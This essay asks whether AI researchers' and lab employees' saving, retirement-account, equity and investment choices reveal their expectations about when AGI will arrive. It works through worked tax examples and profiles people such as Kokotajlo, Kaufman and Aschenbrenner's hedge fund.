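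The pension story comes second-hand from a London policy worker, who recalled meeting the alignment researcher at a party and warned readers that his memory was only so-so. The researcher said his colleagues all doubted they would need a pension. If they worked in Britain, as the setting suggests, paying the minimum would normally still have earned them an employer contribution, so they probably weren't turning down free money. British savers usually can't withdraw from a pension before 55 (57 from 2028), so extra contributions are a worse deal for someone with short timelines than they would be in the US.

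Two people who replied to the story said they were still paying into their pensions, and one of them joked that people who work on preventing catastrophe can treat the pension as a performance bonus. Another regretted every dollar in his Australian pension after Google and OpenAI announced new models in February 2024. He explained that his best guess for when AGI would arrive had hardly changed, but he now thought a very long wait was less likely. Pension decisions should depend on the chance of a long wait. If two engineers both think AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, but one sees a 5% chance that it won't have arrived by 2060 and the other sees 30%, the second has much more reason to save.

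### An OpenAI employee's plan

Kokotajlo's disclosure is the most useful because he worked at OpenAI and gave his timeline and his financial plan together. In early 2024 he put the chance of AGI arriving at 15% for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and 10% for 2027. His yearly figures fell to 2% by 2031, leaving about a 22% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2035. He said he couldn't discuss all his reasons because of his job, but that people could work out most of them from public information.

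Kokotajlo was replying to advice about retirement accounts, which didn't suit money that the saver would need soon. He said he expected to need his within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at about 50%. When another participant asked what he would use the money for, he said he would donate large parts of it, some to charities such as GiveDirectly and some to work on making AGI go better.

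This plan follows from his stated views on timing, and he made it before anyone could know how 2024 and 2025 would turn out. He planned to give the money away rather than spend it on himself, so until he donated it, his bank records would have looked like those of someone saving for a house.

### Jeff Kaufman's case for retirement accounts

Jeff Kaufman is the biosecurity worker who also argued for donating before Anthropic's staff do. He had met people who kept their savings in ordinary accounts rather than retirement accounts because they expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. He thought this was usually a mistake in the US. He argued that even people with strong views on AI should see a fair chance of reaching old age in a world where they need money, and that they can withdraw retirement savings earlier than they tend to think. US law also protects much of this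 money from creditors in a bankruptcy, and officials often ignore it when deciding who qualifies for benefits or student aid.

An employer's match makes the case much stronger, even if it is less generous than the dollar-for-dollar match at Lena's lab. With a 50% match and the same tax and penalty, an engineer who contributes $10,000 and withdraws the $15,000 early keeps $8,250, against $6,500 if she takes the $10,000 as wages. At this tax rate, it takes a match of 18% to offset the penalty, rather than the roughly 10% one reader suggested, because the penalty applies to the whole withdrawal and not just to the part left after tax. Some plans don't allow withdrawals until the employee leaves the company.

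Refusing an employer's retirement match is still much stronger evidence than accepting one, but nobody in the table has reported refusing one while working at a lab.

Kaufman's main example, a Roth 401(k), drew the most serious objection. Savers pay income tax before putting money into a Roth account and can withdraw everything tax-free after age 59½. If they withdraw the growth earlier, they normally owe income tax on it plus a 10% penalty. The critic pointed out that people who expect AGI soon often invest in AI companies, so nearly all of such an account may be growth. At the top federal rates, an early withdrawal would cost 47% of that growth, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary taxable account. Growth outside the Roth account would therefore be worth 44% more per dollar to someone who never reaches 59½ or has no use for money by then.

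Kaufman answered with an example. A saver earns $100,000, pays tax at 24% on income and 15% on capital gains, and her investments grow to 2.6 times their starting value. He concluded that a Roth account was only slightly worse than an ordinary one if she needed the money early. But his calculation taxed the whole amount she sold from the ordinary account, when she would owe tax only on the gain. With that corrected, the choice looks like this:

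| Account | If she withdraws everything early | If she withdraws it after 59½ |
|---|---|---|
| Roth 401(k) | $156,000 | $198,000 |
| Ordinary account | $179,000 | $179,000 |

The Roth account loses her $23,000 if she withdraws the money early and gains her about $18,000 if she leaves it alone until 59½. If a dollar is equally useful to her in both cases, she should choose the Roth only if she sees at least a 56% chance of leaving the money alone. Kokotajlo plainly thought his own chance was lower. A third option is a traditional 401(k), where the saver pays income tax on withdrawals instead of contributions. She can move the money into a Roth account, pay the income tax then, and after five years withdraw the amount she moved without a penalty. With Kaufman's figures, this gives her around $180,000 if she withdraws early, about as much as the ordinary account, and she keeps most of the tax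 advantage if AGI doesn't come.

The critic, who was 41, followed this reasoning himself. He preferred traditional contributions because he expected an explosion in AI capabilities well before he turned 59½, and he kept his existing Roth savings as insurance against AI progress collapsing. His timeline affected which type of account he used, so someone who checked only whether he was saving for retirement would have missed it. The type of account isn't a reliable clue either, since people with high salaries often choose traditional accounts to get the deduction while their tax rate is high.

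### How much less a believer should save

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* gives a simple rule of estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement and saving that percentage of the normal amount. It makes exceptions for people with a generous employer match and people whose jobs AI is about to take, who have more reason to save.

The essay also concedes that a careful saver might want somewhat more than the rule suggests. A small model shows why. Suppose a woman divides her money between now and a retirement of equal length, with no interest, and every doubling of her spending in either period is worth the same to her. If q is the chance that she will need the retirement money, she chooses the amount s to save, as a fraction of her wealth, that maximises

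ln(1 − s) + q ln(s)

The best share to save is s = q / (1 + q), where q is the probability that she will need the money. Someone who is sure she will need it saves half, so the amount saved relative to that level is 2q / (1 + q).

| Chance that she will need the money | Saving under the simple rule | Saving in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% of normal | 89% of normal |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 22% | 22% | 36% |
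| 5% | 5% | 10% |

She saves more than the rule suggests because running out of money in old age would be so unpleasant. Even if she thinks there is a 50% chance that savings will be useless, she should still save two-thirds of the normal amount. A person with children, a mortgage or a taste for travel could easily save that little without having any opinion about AI. Only someone very confident about AGI and its effect on money, as Soares seems to be, should cut saving enough for others to notice.

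A pause in saving also costs less than it seems. Readers of Kaufman's advice discussed a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman about researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, who stopped saving for retirement after the Second World War because they expected a nuclear war. A man born in 1964 recalled that many people around him in his youth had thought long-term plans were pointless, and said that those who spent everything would have regretted it.

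The writer Gwern disagreed, noting that nobody had mentioned any of these RAND researchers ending up poor. They were in demand for well-paid work and could start saving again when the war didn't come. He expected people who worry about AI to learn a great deal within five to ten years, and if AGI arrived safely, they would be investing at the start of a huge boom.

His point about starting again is easy to check. An engineer who saves $10,000 a year from age 30 to 65, at a return of 5% after inflation, retires with about $900,000. If she saves nothing for the first five years, she can reach the same sum by saving $13,600 a year from 35. A lab employee with a high salary could easily do that. Her empty 401(k) would therefore be weaker evidence that she expects AGI soon than if it put her retirement at risk. Soares runs a nonprofit and has no lab stock to fall back on, so the decision probably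 costs him more.

### Spending sooner

Short timelines can also change how people spend. One forum user said her timeline had shortened by about twenty years within a few months, and that this felt like a terminal diagnosis. She sought counselling, started spending more freely on her quality of life, threw more parties, and donated only to work on preventing human extinction. But she was still saving for retirement. She was just moving into a career in AI at the time, so she probably didn't work at a lab.

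Evidence on lab employees' spending is mostly anecdotal. Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that "these next five years might be the last few years that I work" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*). In August 2026 she married Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, at a Tuscan-style villa in California. She joked that she had told her wedding planners the theme was a European garden on the cusp of the singularity (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). Someone who expected money to lose its importance by 2029 might pay for a large wedding, but wealthy couples have large weddings anyway.

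### Giving up equity in order to speak

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign exit papers that banned criticism of the company. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. He estimated this was at least 85% of his family's net worth, which would have left them with around $350,000. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* cites Vox's finding that departing staff in two cases had seven days to accept the terms. OpenAI later promised that former staff could keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore probably lost nothing, but his refusal is relevant here because he was ready to lose the equity.

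Kokotajlo said he refused because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he didn't yet know what he would want to say. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have refused for the same reason. Short timelines would still make refusal more attractive, because they leave less time to use the money or to give a useful warning. But Kokotajlo had planned to donate much of his savings before AGI, so he was also risking gifts he considered unusually valuable. He must have thought his freedom to speak was worth more than what $2 million could do.

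His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere about the dangers, but it adds less to what is known about his timeline, which he had already described in detail. If another employee gave up the same sum without stating a timeline, an observer would learn more about her principles than about when she expects AGI.

Jacob Coxon made a similar choice at Anthropic in September 2026, when he resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which is a response to the charge that warnings about extinction are a way to sell shares.

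Short timelines alone don't easily explain when Coxon left. If he expected a catastrophe at the end of 2029, two more months at Anthropic would have taken about 5% of the remaining time, and he could then have spent the proceeds on preventing it. He may have been unwilling to help build the technology for another day, or have thought people would be more likely to believe a man who left with nothing. Either reason would also make sense if he expected AGI ten years later.

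### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner has made by far the largest known bet by a former lab employee on his own forecast. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was close and that few people outside San Francisco had noticed. He started a hedge fund of the same name to invest based on that view. He said on a podcast that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI, and that investors could perhaps make 100 times their money if markets came to expect AGI. By October 2025, almost all of his net worth was in the fund, according to a spokesperson.

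The fund bought shares in companies that supply chips, power and data centres, and bet against industries that AI might damage. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists its quarterly returns, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the result for the summer of 2026. Together with Goldman's figure for early 2025, they show what would have happened to $100 that an investor put in at the start of that year:

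| Period | Return | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% | $147 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +33% | $196 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +56% | $305 |
| First half of 2026 | +439% | $1,644 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% | $575 |

That investor still had almost six times what she had put in, but someone who joined at the end of June 2026 had lost nearly two-thirds of her money. The Decoder reported that Aschenbrenner had been asking investors for new money days before the collapse.

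Borrowing greatly increased the fund's losses in July 2026. Roytburg reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. An investor who borrows $3 for every $1 of her own loses all her money if her stocks fall by 25%. That month, some of the memory-chip stocks Aschenbrenner favoured fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and those sales pushed prices down further while rivals bet against its holdings. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run. The fund sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below the market price, and lost 67% that month. He told investors, "We let you down this month," according to Sen and Saini (2026).

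Reports of the fund's size before the crash range from just over $20 billion to $45 billion. A 67% loss that left about $10 billion implies a starting size of around $30 billion.

None of this shows that Aschenbrenner's forecast was wrong, and Varun credits him with predicting the AI boom well before most investors. But an investor who borrows heavily also has to be right about prices every month until AGI arrives, because the bank must be paid in the meantime. Under the logarithmic assumption used for Tom, the hypothetical engineer, no possible gain justifies a real risk of losing everything. So a lab employee who declines to borrow to bet on AI may be just as confident about AGI as Aschenbrenner, and more realistic about how far stocks can fall before it arrives.

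The fund is stronger evidence of belief than any share sale by lab staff. Aschenbrenner didn't receive these investments as pay, no lock-up forced him to hold them, and he invested nearly all his own money alongside his clients'. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, told Goldman that he was "literally putting my money where my mouth is".

Two things weaken this evidence a little. First, a fund manager also earns fees on other people's money. At the traditional 20% of profits, a 47% gain on $1 billion of clients' money earns his firm $94 million, so he has good reason to promote an exciting forecast whether or not he believes it. Aschenbrenner was also in his early twenties when he started, so he probably had far less to lose than to gain. Second, a sceptic could have bought the same stocks. Anyone who expected companies to spend heavily on data centres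 could have profited from chip and power stocks in 2025, even if she thought the spending would never produce AGI.

Aschenbrenner's later statements are bolder than his current holdings. In a letter of November 24, 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" and expected Nvidia, gold and property to lose value (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). But his fund had stopped borrowing and had suspended short selling, the usual way to profit from falling prices, so he was taking less risk on this forecast than on his earlier ones. He may borrow again. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* cites a Financial Times report that he had discussed new loans with banks and might raise more capital in 2027.

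The same letter suggests that selling shares doesn't necessarily mean the seller doubts AGI. The fund held an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic stock before the company listed. Aschenbrenner wrote that he might move some money out of Anthropic, even though he thought the shares were attractive at the IPO price. If an Anthropic engineer had sold for the same reason, critics would probably have cited her sale as proof that insiders don't expect AGI.

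### Homes, mortgages and financial advisers

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the Anthropic staff who planned to buy family homes have done so, or how they paid.

How employees pay for a home could reveal more about their beliefs than whether they buy one. Suppose an engineer has a $1 million mortgage at 6.5% over thirty years, and receives $1 million after tax from a tender offer. She can clear the loan at once, or keep it and pay about $6,300 a month. If she is certain that money will be useless in three years, she expects to pay only about $228,000 on the loan before then, which leaves the rest of the $1 million to spend or give away. Paying off the house would be a strange choice for her, but a sensible one for a colleague who expects AGI just as soon and fears losing her job to it, because she would no longer risk losing her home if she couldn't make the mortgage payments.

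The wealth adviser Jonny Jonson mentioned paying off a house as something share sales make possible, but he did not count how many of his clients had done it. His clients are also a skewed sample, because someone who expects the world to end by 2030 has little reason to hire a financial planner.

Jonson told Gioino that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had become worried that one company would win the whole market. He said equity could feel like "a concentrated emotional bet" to those who had joined late. This worry gives people a reason to sell whenever they expect AGI to arrive. He also described a client who had asked an AI system whether to sell in a tender offer and felt confident in its answer. Jonson's firm then brought up taxes, the danger of holding too much of one stock, the need for cash and the client's long-term goals. When the client added these points, the system changed its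 analysis. Nobody in Jonson's account mentioned when AGI would arrive.

Other employees may not be making a decision. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July with stock he couldn't sell. He told Fortune (2026) that he worried about what would happen to it, but suspected that most of his former colleagues were busy with their jobs and hardly thought about their stock.
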